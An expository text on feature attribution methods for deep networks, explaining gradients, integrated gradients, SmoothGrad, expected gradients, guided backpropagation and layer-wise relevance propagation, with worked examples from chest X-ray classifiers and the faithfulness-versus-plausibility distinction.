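# Feature attribution for deep networks: computational cost and readability for human experts

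## What is a feature attribution, and what should it tell a clinician?

Feature attribution is a family of techniques that explain a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each input a score for its contribution to that prediction. The inputs might be the laboratory values in a blood test or the pixels in an image. Researchers developed most current methods for deep neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of learned numbers (parameters) that nobody can interpret one by one. In radiology, the scores usually appear as colours laid over the scan. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (Durak, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues, 2026) calls these overlays the most widely used kind of AI explanation in the specialty.

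*CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) describes a chest X-ray classifier that is old now but still has all the parts this section needs in an example. The 121-layer network takes a frontal chest X-ray and returns a probability of pneumonia, together with a heatmap of the areas most indicative of the disease. On 420 test images it reached an F1 score (a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms) of 0.435, against an average of 0.387 for four radiologists, who had to work without the patients' histories.

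### From pixels to a score and back

The classifier is a function whose input is a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, x_N), here the brightness of each pixel. CheXNet shrinks every radiograph to 224 by 224 pixels, so N is 50,176. The classifier's output is a class score S(x), also called a logit, which a last step converts into the probability of pneumonia. A score of 0 becomes 50%, and a score of 2 becomes about 88%. For classifiers, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) takes the score, not the probability, as the quantity to explain.

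The forward pass computes the score from the pixels, layer by layer. The backward pass works back from the class score to the pixels, using the chain rule of calculus to compute derivatives at each layer. The result is the gradient, a list of partial derivatives ∂S/∂xᵢ, one per pixel. Each is the rate at which the pneumonia score would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter and the others stayed the same. Training a network requires the same procedure, so standard deep-learning libraries already include it, and *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) cites this ease of implementation as a reason attribution methods are so common.

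A feature's gradient can differ from its contribution to the output. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a formula for an investor's capital after ten years, 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the sums put into two investments. The gradient is 1.05 for the first and 10 for the second, whatever the sums. But an investor who puts 1,000 into the first and 50 into the second gets 1,050 from the first and 500 from the second, so the investment with the smaller gradient contributes more. In this example, multiplying each gradient by the sum invested gives the contribution. In a deep network, the gradient changes from one input to the next, and attribution methods differ largely in how they handle that.

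A feature's contribution is also relative to a baseline, a reference input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. Some methods guarantee completeness, meaning that the scores add up to the model's output for the input minus its output for the baseline. If the model's pneumonia output is 2 for the patient's radiograph and −3 for a black image, the pixel scores then sum to 5. Air normally appears black on a radiograph, so a black baseline looks more like clear lung than like missing information. Sarpong and Commey list other common baselines, including the average of the training data and a blurred copy of the image, and each changes what the scores measure.

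An attribution map, also known as a heatmap or saliency map, shows the scores as colours arranged in the shape of the image. Red commonly marks pixels that raised the class score and blue those that lowered it.

The computation between input and score depends on the architecture. A convolutional network such as CheXNet slides many layers of small filters across the image, so that early filters respond to edges and later ones to larger structures. In a network of CheXNet's design, the grid of positions shrinks to 7 by 7 cells by the last convolutional layer, with each cell corresponding to a block of 32 by 32 pixels. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. Its layers then mix information between all the patches through attention, which computes how much weight each patch should have in updating every other. A language model is usually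 a transformer that takes in text as tokens (words or fragments of words) and computes a score for every token that could come next. The attribution then divides the score of one candidate token, instead of the pneumonia score, among the tokens that came before.

### Two families of methods

Backpropagation-based methods send the gradient, or a modified signal, backward through the network. One forward and one backward pass give the scores for all the inputs at once. Some of these methods repeat the passes, but Ancona and colleagues point out that the number of repetitions does not depend on the number of inputs.

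Perturbation-based methods change or remove inputs, run the forward pass again and record how the output changes, without using the network's internals. The simplest method, occlusion, removes one feature at a time, and the attribution of feature i is S(x) − S(x with xᵢ set to 0). If covering a patch of the left lower lung with a grey square lowers the pneumonia score from 2 to 0.5, that patch has an attribution of 1.5.

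Occluding a radiograph one pixel at a time would take CheXNet 50,176 extra forward passes. Using squares of 16 by 16 pixels reduces that to 196, but the size of the square affects the attributions. Ancona and colleagues occluded a photograph with squares of several sizes, and only the bigger ones produced a map concentrated on the main subject. Deep networks are nonlinear, so the effect of removing a hundred pixels together is not the sum of the effects of removing each alone.

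Occlusion is slow, but each score is a change in the output that anyone with access to the network can reproduce. The score that a backward pass gives to a single pixel usually can't be interpreted this way, and completeness gives such a meaning only to the sum of the scores. *Explainable deep learning models in medical image analysis* (2020) says that the faster methods weaken this link to the output. It adds that methods which score evidence both for and against a class tend to produce fine-grained noise that can make their results seem spurious. Occlusion can also mislead, because a radiograph with a grey square on it is unlike anything in the training data and the network may respond to it oddly. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and want authors to state theirs alongside the map.

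Neither family establishes causes in the patient. Suppose a network predicts pneumonia from laboratory values and gives a high score to C-reactive protein, a blood marker of inflammation. The marker raised the prediction, but lowering it would not necessarily make the patient better. Sarpong and Commey count confusing attribution with causation among the major sources of misinterpretation in high-stakes fields.

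### Faithful, plausible, useful

People who call a heatmap "good" may mean that it is faithful, plausible or useful. It is faithful if its scores reflect what the network computes, plausible if they match what a human expert would point to, and useful if people make better decisions with it than with the prediction alone. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) wrote that researchers often confused faithfulness and plausibility, which they considered dangerous. They gave the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that does not reflect the model's reasoning.

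Chest radiographs provide an example of faithfulness without plausibility. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) reproduced CheXNet and trained it on radiographs from two hospital systems, Mount Sinai in New York, where 34.2% of the images were labelled as pneumonia, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% were. These rates differ so much that ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). A network that can recognise the hospital can therefore reach a fairly high AUC without detecting pneumonia. A second network, trained to identify the hospital system, was right for more than 99.9% of the images from these two. Its heatmaps highlighted the corners of the image, where technicians place a metal token to mark left and right.

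If the pneumonia network also relies on the token, a faithful map of its score would highlight a piece of metal outside the lungs. A radiologist would rightly find that absurd, but the fault would lie in the network, and the map would have revealed it. Zech and colleagues published such maps only for the network that identifies the hospital, so the token's part in the pneumonia score is an inference. It is a reasonable one because the pneumonia network's AUC fell from 0.931 on new images from the two training sites to 0.815 at a third, in Indiana. The token was also not the only clue to the hospital. On average, about 36 of the 49 cells in the final grid were each enough to identify an NIH image with at least 95% certainty, and the published examples stood out so clearly partly because the researchers had subtracted the average.

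A map can be plausible without being faithful. If software painted the lower lungs red on every radiograph flagged as pneumonia, without ever consulting the network, radiologists would often agree with it. Durak and colleagues consider a plausible but unfaithful map the more worrying failure, because nobody can tell it from a faithful one by looking. They recount an experiment that revealed something close to this in real methods. Adebayo and colleagues progressively replaced a network's learned parameters with random ones, and several popular methods kept producing similar heatmaps. Much of what those maps showed must have come from edges and textures in the image rather than from anything the network had learned.

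An attribution can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical text classifier whose heatmap marks random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users find the content-word maps more convincing, so they trust the classifier more when it is right and make better decisions, even though the maps show nothing about how it works. A trial in which doctors make better decisions is therefore not evidence that the maps are faithful. A faithful map may also be of no use, for example if it marks a shadow that the radiologist has already seen and so changes no decision.

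Plausibility is easier to measure than faithfulness. According to *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), researchers often compare a model's highlights with ones that people have marked, or ask people to judge them. Faithfulness can't be checked against a known correct explanation, since anyone who already knew what the network computes would not need the explanation. Researchers therefore use indirect tests, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) reports that these can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. For example, if a patient has pneumonia in both lungs, a map that marks only one side may pass a test of whether the marked region is enough to produce the prediction, but fail a test of whether the prediction depends on that region.

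Improving an explanation's plausibility does not reliably improve its faithfulness, or vice versa. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) examined training methods that use a network's own explanations to guide it, and found that they improved plausibility more reliably than faithfulness.

### What a developer wants and what a clinician wants

A developer looks at maps to find bugs, and finding the metal token was a success for this purpose. A noisy method may be good enough here, because a developer can pool maps from many patients. Zech and colleagues averaged theirs over a sample of images, and the averaged map highlighted the corners. Jin, Sergeeva and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Deep Learning in Healthcare*, observed that deployed explanation tools mostly served engineers in this way and did little for end users.

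A clinician looking at one patient's attribution map has little time to decide whether to believe the model's result. *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020) describes attributions as valuable because they let clinicians quickly compare the features behind a prediction with what they already know. In *Guidelines and Evaluation of Clinical Explainable AI in Medical Image Analysis*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2022) drew on a study with 30 neurosurgeons to describe that comparison. In their account, the doctor judges whether the map looks reasonable and accepts or rejects the result accordingly.

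Judging a prediction by how plausible its map looks depends on two conditions that the doctor cannot check from a single map. First, the map must be faithful to the network. Otherwise an odd-looking map may lead the doctor to reject a correct prediction, and a plausible one may make a wrong prediction more convincing. Second, the network's errors must tend to come with odd-looking maps, a property that these guidelines call informative plausibility. This condition can fail because a network can rely on the right region and still be wrong. The guidelines have a separate requirement for computing time, because an explanation that arrives after the decision is no help.

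A faithful map marks where the relevant information lies, as *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023) notes, but the reader still has to work out what that information means. Red over the left lower lung could reflect an infection, a nodule or the border of the heart.

### The claim about scale

Backpropagation produces attribution maps with so little compute that every scan can have one. The claim to test is that maps produced this way are harder for clinicians to read and trust, and that the problem worsens as models and datasets get larger.

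Jin, Sergeeva and colleagues describe faithfulness and ease of understanding as often at odds, because a complex decision may need a complex explanation. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) lists sensitivity to gradient noise in very deep networks among the weaknesses of Grad-CAM++, a popular heatmap method.

There are also reasons for doubt. The size of a map depends on the input, not on the number of parameters. The network that Zech and colleagues used had about 7 million parameters, and one a thousand times larger would still give a 224 by 224 radiograph at most 50,176 pixel scores. Larger training sets with images from many hospitals might weaken a network's dependence on any one hospital's tokens, but they could also strengthen it. In the study by Zech and colleagues, knowing the hospital helped predict pneumonia because the training data pooled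 two hospitals with very different pneumonia rates. When they equalised the rates, the gap between internal and external performance nearly disappeared (0.739 against 0.732).

"Larger" can refer to the parameters, the training set or the input, and these may have different effects. A map can also be easy to read but untrustworthy. The claim that maps are hard to read because they take little compute also needs a comparison. If occlusion maps of the same large network are just as hard to read, the difficulty comes from the network or from heatmaps in general, not from backpropagation.

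## How is a gradient turned into importance scores?

A backward pass produces one derivative per pixel. Some attribution methods draw these derivatives directly as a map, while others multiply them by the input or average them over many inputs. All the methods in this section leave the backward pass unchanged.

### The plain gradient

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the gradient itself as the importance map. They started from a linear classifier, whose class score is S(x) = w₁x₁ + … + w_N·x_N + b. The size of the weight wᵢ shows how strongly pixel i affects the score. A deep network's score is not a linear function of the pixels, but a linear function approximates it near a given image (the first-order Taylor expansion). The weights of that function are the partial derivatives ∂S/∂xᵢ at the image.

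The chain rule gives these derivatives. Suppose unit j in some layer computes a weighted sum zⱼ = Σᵢ wⱼᵢxᵢ + bⱼ and passes it through a ReLU (rectified linear unit), the function max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0. The derivative of the unit's output with respect to xᵢ is wⱼᵢ if zⱼ is positive and 0 if it is negative. A pixel affects the class score along many routes through the network. Ancona and colleagues write the gradient as a sum over these routes, where each term is the product of the derivatives along one route. Any route through a ReLU with a negative input contributes 0. The backward pass computes the same sum without listing the routes. It starts with 1 at the class score and works back layer by layer, multiplying by the weights and setting the signal to 0 at each ReLU whose input was negative.

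Simonyan and colleagues drew the map by taking the absolute value of each derivative and, for colour photographs, keeping the largest of a pixel's three values. They also tested whether the maps locate objects, using a network trained on 1.2 million photographs with category labels but no outlines or boxes. They picked out the pixels with the largest values, extended the selection to similarly coloured areas and drew a box around the selected area. In a 2013 localisation contest, this method had an error rate of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner. The gradient therefore carries information about where the object is, although the colour matching also contributed to the method's accuracy.

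A large derivative need not mean a large contribution, as the investment example in the previous section showed. Ancona and colleagues distinguish local attributions, which measure sensitivity to small changes, from global ones, which measure contribution relative to a baseline. Sensitivity is the right measure for someone who wants to change the output, for example by slightly altering an image to fool the classifier. A doctor who wants to know why the network flagged a particular patient's radiograph needs a measure of contribution.

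Displaying gradients as a map requires choosing whether to keep their sign and how to handle extreme values. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found that absolute values gave clearer maps for everyday photographs. They suggested that the sign in these images depends on context. Brightening a white ball on a dark background may raise the score for "ball", while brightening a dark ball on a light background may lower it. The sign was informative for handwritten digits, which are always white in their data. They also found that a few pixels had far larger gradients than the rest. Unless they capped these values at about the 99th percentile, the map could be almost entirely black.

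### Multiplying by the input

Gradient times input gives feature i the score xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ. This calculation worked for the investor, and it is exact for any linear model S(x) = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ + b. The derivative with respect to xᵢ is wᵢ, so feature i gets wᵢxᵢ, which is how much S would fall if xᵢ became 0. The feature scores sum to S(x) − b, which equals S(x) − S(0), so they are complete relative to a baseline of zeros.

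In a nonlinear network, the product is only an estimate. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes it as a first-order approximation of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. A more general version replaces xᵢ with xᵢ − x′ᵢ, the distance from some reference point x′. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) point out in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* that a feature then gets a high score only if it differs from its reference value and the output is sensitive to it.

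Sarpong and Commey write that gradient times input is complete only for linear models, which is slightly too strict. In a ReLU network without bias terms (the constants bⱼ), doubling every input doubles S(x), which is enough to make the products sum to S(x). But most networks have biases, and these can make the importance scores jump. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives the example of a unit that computes ReLU(x − 10). At x = 9.99, the output and the importance score are both 0. At x = 10.01, the output is only 0.01 but the importance score is 10.01, and the bias accounts for the remaining −10. Two nearly identical patients could therefore get very different importance scores for nearly identical predictions.

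Multiplying the gradient by the input makes maps look sharper, but Smilkov and colleagues warn that some of the sharpness may come from the image. An edge between black and white in the photograph can produce an edge in the map even if the gradient has none there. If black has the value 0, black pixels always score 0, so the map for a classifier that correctly recognises a black ball on a white background would not show the ball.

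### Saturation

A network with two inputs and one ReLU is enough to show a more basic failure:

f(x₁, x₂) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)

Shrikumar and colleagues use a network of this kind, in which the output equals x₁ + x₂ until the sum reaches 1 and then stays at 1. The inputs could represent two signs of pneumonia that both count as evidence until the output reaches 1.

At the baseline (0, 0), the ReLU receives 1, so the output is 1 − 1 = 0. At the input (1, 0.5), it receives 1 − 1 − 0.5 = −0.5 and returns 0, so the output is 1. Both inputs affect the output only through the ReLU, whose slope is 0 when it receives a negative value. Both derivatives are therefore 0, and multiplying them by 1 and 0.5 still gives 0. Both methods give each input an importance score of 0, although together the inputs raised the output from 0 to 1.

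This is called saturation. The output has levelled off, so its gradient no longer reflects the earlier rise. The gradient still correctly measures sensitivity, because a small change to either input leaves the output at 1, but it doesn't measure how much each input contributed to that output.

Saturation also affects occlusion. Shrikumar and colleagues consider the point (1, 1), where setting either input to 0 leaves the output at 1 because the other input is enough. Occluding one input at a time would therefore give both a score of 0. In a radiograph with pneumonia in both lungs, each lung could likewise score 0 if either were enough for the prediction.

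### Integrated gradients

In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) defined a formal requirement called sensitivity. If an input and its baseline differ in a single feature and give different outputs, that feature must get a non-zero score. The plain gradient violates this requirement. In the one-input network 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 2, but the gradient at x = 2 is 0.

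Their method, integrated gradients, collects gradients along the whole way from the baseline x′ to the input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from baseline to input. The integral is the average derivative along that line, and the method multiplies it by the change in feature i from baseline to input. If the baseline is a black image, the line consists of the same radiograph at every brightness from black to normal.

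In the example network, the line from (0, 0) to (1, 0.5) consists of the points (α, 0.5α), whose coordinates sum to 1.5α. Until this sum reaches 1, at α = 2/3, both derivatives are 1. After that both are 0. The average derivative is therefore 2/3 for each input, and the scores are:

IG₁ = 1 · 2/3 = 2/3

IG₂ = 0.5 · 2/3 = 1/3

The attributions sum to 1, which is f(1, 0.5) − f(0, 0), so completeness holds in this example. It holds in general because, by the chain rule, the terms (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂S/∂xᵢ sum to the rate at which the score changes along the line. Adding up that rate from start to finish gives the total change in the score.

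Completeness implies sensitivity, because if only one feature differs from the baseline, it must receive the entire change in output. Sundararajan and colleagues list further axioms that the method satisfies. Two networks that give the same output for every input get the same attributions, even if their internal structures differ (implementation invariance). A feature that never affects the output gets 0. If a network is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs (linearity). If swapping two features never changes the output, and they have equal values in both the input and the baseline, they get equal scores (symmetry).

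The 2017 paper also argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its type with these properties. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the 2017 paper's uniqueness claims. It gives four corrected versions, one of which combines linearity, completeness, zero scores for irrelevant features and a stronger condition on symmetric inputs. Such theorems justify how the method divides up a difference in output, but they don't guarantee that the resulting map is readable or that the difference is the one a doctor cares about.

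Software replaces the integral with an average over a finite number of steps. In the example, ten evenly spaced steps ending at the input give 0.6 and 0.3, which sum to 0.9, and a hundred steps give 0.66 and 0.33. A single step taken at the input gives gradient times input when the baseline is zero. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of the correct total, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They advise developers to check the sum and add steps if it is off. This check is a useful test of the arithmetic, but the sum can be correct even when the baseline is poorly chosen.

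### How the baseline and the path change the answer

Completeness fixes only the sum of the scores. The same input to the example network can get quite different attributions:

| Baseline | Path to (1, 0.5) | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | straight line | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| (0, 0) | x₁ rises first, then x₂ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 0) | x₂ rises first, then x₁ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
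| (0, 0.5) | straight line | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| (1, 0) | straight line | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When x₁ rises first, it brings the output to 1 and leaves no credit for x₂. Such paths break symmetry because, at the input (1, 1), the feature that rises first gets all the credit even though the two are equal. The straight line gives each feature 1/2. Averaging over every order also treats equal inputs equally, so symmetry alone is not a reason to prefer the straight line. Sundararajan and colleagues compare the two approaches on the function min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), with a baseline of zeros. Integrated gradients gives the whole output of 1 to x₁, the smaller input, whereas averaging over orders gives each input 1/2. The researchers concede that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective.

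The last two rows of the table show the effect of the baseline. With the baseline (0, 0.5), x₂ already has its final value, so x₂ − x′₂ is 0 and x₂ gets a score of 0. With the baseline (1, 0), the output is already 1 at the start, so there is no difference in output to explain.

For the same reason, a black baseline gives black pixels a score of 0. This is a problem in medical images, where a dark region can be the abnormality. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, give the example of pneumothorax, in which air escapes into the space around the lung and part of the X-ray can lack the normal lung markings. They propose using a generative model to produce a healthy version of the same patient's image, which then serves as the baseline. The map then compares the patient's image with a healthy-looking version instead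 of a black rectangle, so it explains why the network predicts disease for one and not the other.

Researchers compared baselines by measuring how much of the attribution fell outside the region that annotators had marked as diseased. On chest X-rays, most of it fell outside with every baseline: 92% with black, 90% with white, 87% with a blurred copy of the image and 85% with the better of two healthy versions. On brain MRI scans, black did much better than blurring (65% against 81%), and the share was as low as 60% with healthy versions. No conventional baseline was best everywhere.

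These figures measure plausibility. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that a classifier may use information outside the marked region. Under their formula, however, if the healthy version differs from the original only in the diseased area, every other pixel scores exactly 0. If the network relied on the metal token from the previous section and the healthy version kept that token, the map would leave the token out. The map would look cleaner but hide the network's reliance on the token.

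The baseline also determines how to read negative scores. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients with a black baseline to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The lesions had positive scores around their edges and negative scores inside, and they concluded that the network focuses on the boundary. But a negative score relative to black means that brightening the pixel from black to its actual value lowered the output, on average. The network may therefore have treated darkness inside the lesion as evidence of disease, in which case an ophthalmologist who took the negative scores as evidence against disease would have misread the map.

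The choice of baseline also has a large effect on ordinary photographs. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tests integrated gradients on 500 images using DiffID, a benchmark where higher is better. The method scored 0.156 with a black baseline, 0.272 with the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the image. In pathology, *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) works with lists of numbers that summarise patches of a tissue slide. A list of zeros may have an unintended meaning, and the average over the dataset tends to favour the most common class, so the method takes its baseline for a tumour slide from slides without tumours. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* recommends that researchers report the baseline and the number of steps, since too few steps can leave the result sensitive to differences in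 staining and scanners.

A weakness of the straight line is that it can pass through images unlike any in the training data. Sarpong and Commey note that nothing in training constrained the gradients for such images. Some variants bend the path or replace it with a gradual unblurring of the image. They keep the same total importance but divide it differently among the pixels.

### SmoothGrad: averaging over noisy copies

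Plain gradient maps of deep networks often look like scattered dots. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the derivatives fluctuate so quickly that their value at any single point means little. They tracked the derivatives for one pixel of a photograph while changing the whole image by an amount too small to see. The classification stayed correct throughout, but the derivatives changed substantially.

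Their remedy, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the image, computes the gradient, repeats this n times and averages the results:

SmoothGradᵢ(x) = (1/n) · Σₖ ∂S(x + εₖ)/∂xᵢ

Each εₖ is a fresh draw of Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The researchers got the best-looking maps when σ was 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 copies.

The method averages each pixel's derivative over noisy copies of the input. It does not blur the finished map, so neighbouring pixels can still have very different scores. Sarpong and Commey show that, with enough copies, the result is the exact gradient of a smoothed score, the average of S(x + ε) over the noise. *DAVE* (2026), which uses similar averaging for vision transformers, describes it as a low-pass filter. Averaging removes components of the gradient that change quickly as the input changes and keeps those that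 are stable. For example, a derivative that flips between +3 and −3 from copy to copy averages to 0. Some software versions take absolute values before averaging, which would give the same pixel a score of 3.

SmoothGrad still measures sensitivity, so it does little to correct for saturation. When noise with σ = 0.2 is added to both inputs of the example network, their sum falls below 1 in only about 4% of the noisy copies. The gradient for each input is 1 in those copies and 0 in the rest, so both scores average about 0.04. Raising σ to 0.5 increases both scores to about 0.24. At both noise levels, the two inputs get equal scores even though x₁ is twice as large as x₂, and the scores do not sum to the change in output.

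It is also uncertain whether the fluctuations that averaging removes are noise. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledged that scattered pixels might be central to the network's decision. They judged the smoothed maps by eye on 200 images and found them more coherent than plain gradients or integrated gradients, which is again a finding about plausibility. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still treats the question as open. If the fluctuations belong to the network's learned function, SmoothGrad produces a more readable map of a slightly different function.

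The noisy copies can also introduce errors. *AdaptGrad* (2024) points out that some of their pixels fall outside the valid range, and puts the resulting share of extra noise at up to 12.6%. A completely black pixel is the extreme case, because half of all noise values would make it darker than black.

### Expected gradients: averaging over baselines

SmoothGrad varies the input. Expected gradients, which Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, introduced, varies the baseline instead. It is the average of integrated gradients over baselines from real data:

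EGᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ]

E is the average over random choices of x′ from the training set and of α between 0 and 1. The software estimates this average by repeatedly drawing one training image and one value of α and computing the expression in brackets, so it doesn't need to compute a full integral for every baseline. Erion and colleagues used 100 such samples for the maps in their paper.

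The scores sum to S(x) minus the average of S over the baselines. Suppose the training data for the example network contained only (0, 0) and (0, 0.5), equally often. Integrated gradients gives (2/3, 1/3) for the first baseline and (1/2, 0) for the second. The averages are 7/12 for x₁ and 1/6 for x₂, which sum to 3/4, the output of 1 minus the average baseline output of 1/4.

Averaging removes the dependence on one arbitrary reference image. A black pixel can now get a nonzero score, because the same pixel is brighter in other images. Erion and colleagues compared methods on 18 benchmarks with synthetic data, and expected gradients did significantly better than the next best method, but the margin over integrated gradients was small. In one test, which kept the features with the highest positive scores and replaced the others with averages, expected gradients reached 3.73 and integrated gradients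 3.67. Plain gradients reached 0.10, barely above the 0.03 of random scores. One might expect this low result, because the test measures how much features contribute to the output, while plain gradients measure how sensitive the output is to them.

When baselines are drawn at random from a dataset, the choice of dataset determines what the input is compared with. If half the training radiographs show pneumonia, the map explains the difference between this patient's score and the average score of a population in which half have pneumonia. According to *Contrastive Integrated Gradients*, the contrast weakens when a randomly drawn baseline belongs to the same class as the input.

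A further problem in radiology is that no two patients' radiographs line up. Images along the line between two chest radiographs show one chest fading into the other, with two sets of ribs, and every difference in posture or anatomy makes xᵢ − x′ᵢ non-zero. In the comparison by Geiger and colleagues, expected gradients put 92% of the attribution on chest X-rays outside the marked region, the same as a black baseline. On brain scans, expected gradients put 75% outside, compared with 65% for the black baseline, and drawing the baselines only from healthy people lowered the 75% to just 74%.

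## What changes when a method rewrites the backward pass?

Integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and expected gradients make up for the weaknesses of a single gradient by running the ordinary backward pass many times. Most of the methods below run it once but change the arithmetic at some layers, and Grad-CAM stops it before it reaches the pixels. The resulting scores are not derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixels, so a reader has to know the replacement rule to know what the colours mean.

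### Deconvolution and guided backpropagation

Zeiler and Fergus introduced deconvolution in 2014, and Springenberg and colleagues introduced guided backpropagation the same year. Both methods differ from the gradient at the ReLU units but handle most layers exactly as the gradient does. A convolution uses the same filter weights on the way back, and a max-pooling layer, which keeps only the largest value in each small window, returns the signal to the position that held that value.

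Suppose a ReLU receives the number z in the forward pass and the signal g from the layer above in the backward pass. Ordinary backpropagation passes g on if z was positive and replaces it with 0 otherwise. Deconvolution passes g on if g is positive, whatever z was. Guided backpropagation passes g on only if both are positive.

| Forward input z | Signal g from above | Gradient | Deconvolution | Guided backpropagation |
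|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −2 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Deconvolution's ReLU rule does not use z, so with z = −2 and g = 3 it sends a signal through a unit that was inactive and had no part in the prediction. In a network made only of convolutions and ReLUs, the deconvolution map for a class would therefore be the same for every image. Max pooling makes the map depend on the image, because the position of the largest value changes from one image to the next. Guided backpropagation restores the dependence on z.

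Both methods also discard negative signals. In the example network from the previous section, f(x₁, x₂) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), the output at (0.25, 0.25) is 0.5 and both derivatives are 1. Raising either input lowers the ReLU's output, which has a weight of −1, so f rises. The signal that reaches the ReLU in the backward pass is therefore −1. Deconvolution and guided backpropagation both set it to 0, so both inputs receive zero attribution even though the network has not saturated. The same could happen in a radiograph. If a unit responds to normal lung markings and lowers the pneumothorax score, the absence of markings reduces the unit's output and raises the score, but neither method can attribute that increase to the missing markings.

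Samek and colleagues describe both methods as biasing the gradient towards positive values. The maps look cleaner than plain gradients because few negative signals are left to cancel positive ones. This cleaner look is not evidence of faithfulness, because guided backpropagation was among the methods whose maps changed little when Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's parameters.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

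Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues published in 2015, starts from the class score instead of its derivative. The score is the "relevance" of the output. Each unit divides its relevance among the units that feed it, layer by layer, until the relevance reaches the inputs. Samek and colleagues compare this to electric current, where whatever flows into a junction must flow out again. In symbols, the conservation principle is:

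Σᵢ Rᵢ (inputs) = … = Σⱼ Rⱼ (any layer) = S(x)

If the pneumonia score is 2, the pixel scores should sum to 2. This resembles completeness, except that it applies at every layer and the user does not choose a baseline.

Conservation fixes the total but leaves open how a unit divides it. Suppose unit j multiplies each incoming activation aᵢ by a weight wᵢⱼ and adds up the products to get zⱼ. The epsilon rule divides the unit's relevance in proportion to these products:

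Rᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢwᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ)) · Rⱼ

A ReLU has one input and one output, so it passes its relevance back unchanged. The small number ε keeps the division stable when positive and negative products nearly cancel. If a unit with relevance 1 has products of 5 and −4.99, their sum is 0.01, and without ε the corresponding inputs would receive 500 and −499. With ε = 0.1, they receive about 45.5 and −45.4. These sum to about 0.09 because ε absorbs most of the relevance, so conservation holds only approximately.

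The gamma rule favours positive contributions by replacing each weight wᵢⱼ with wᵢⱼ + γwᵢⱼ⁺, where wᵢⱼ⁺ is the weight if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The z-plus rule counts only positive contributions. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) gives a more general rule, alpha-beta, which multiplies the positive shares by α and the negative shares by β, with α − β = 1. The z-plus rule is the case α = 1, β = 0.

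For a unit with relevance 3 and two products, 4 and −1, the rules give:

| Rule | Input contributing 4 | Input contributing −1 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon, with ε close to 0 | 4 | −1 | 3 |
| Gamma, with γ = 1 | 3.43 | −0.43 | 3 |
| z-plus | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Alpha-beta, with α = 2 and β = 1 | 6 | −3 | 3 |

All four divisions conserve relevance, but they give the input that contributed negatively to the unit anywhere from 0 to −3. The amount of blue on an LRP map therefore depends partly on the rule. If the class score is positive and every layer uses z-plus, the map contains no blue, no matter how much evidence against the diagnosis the network detected.

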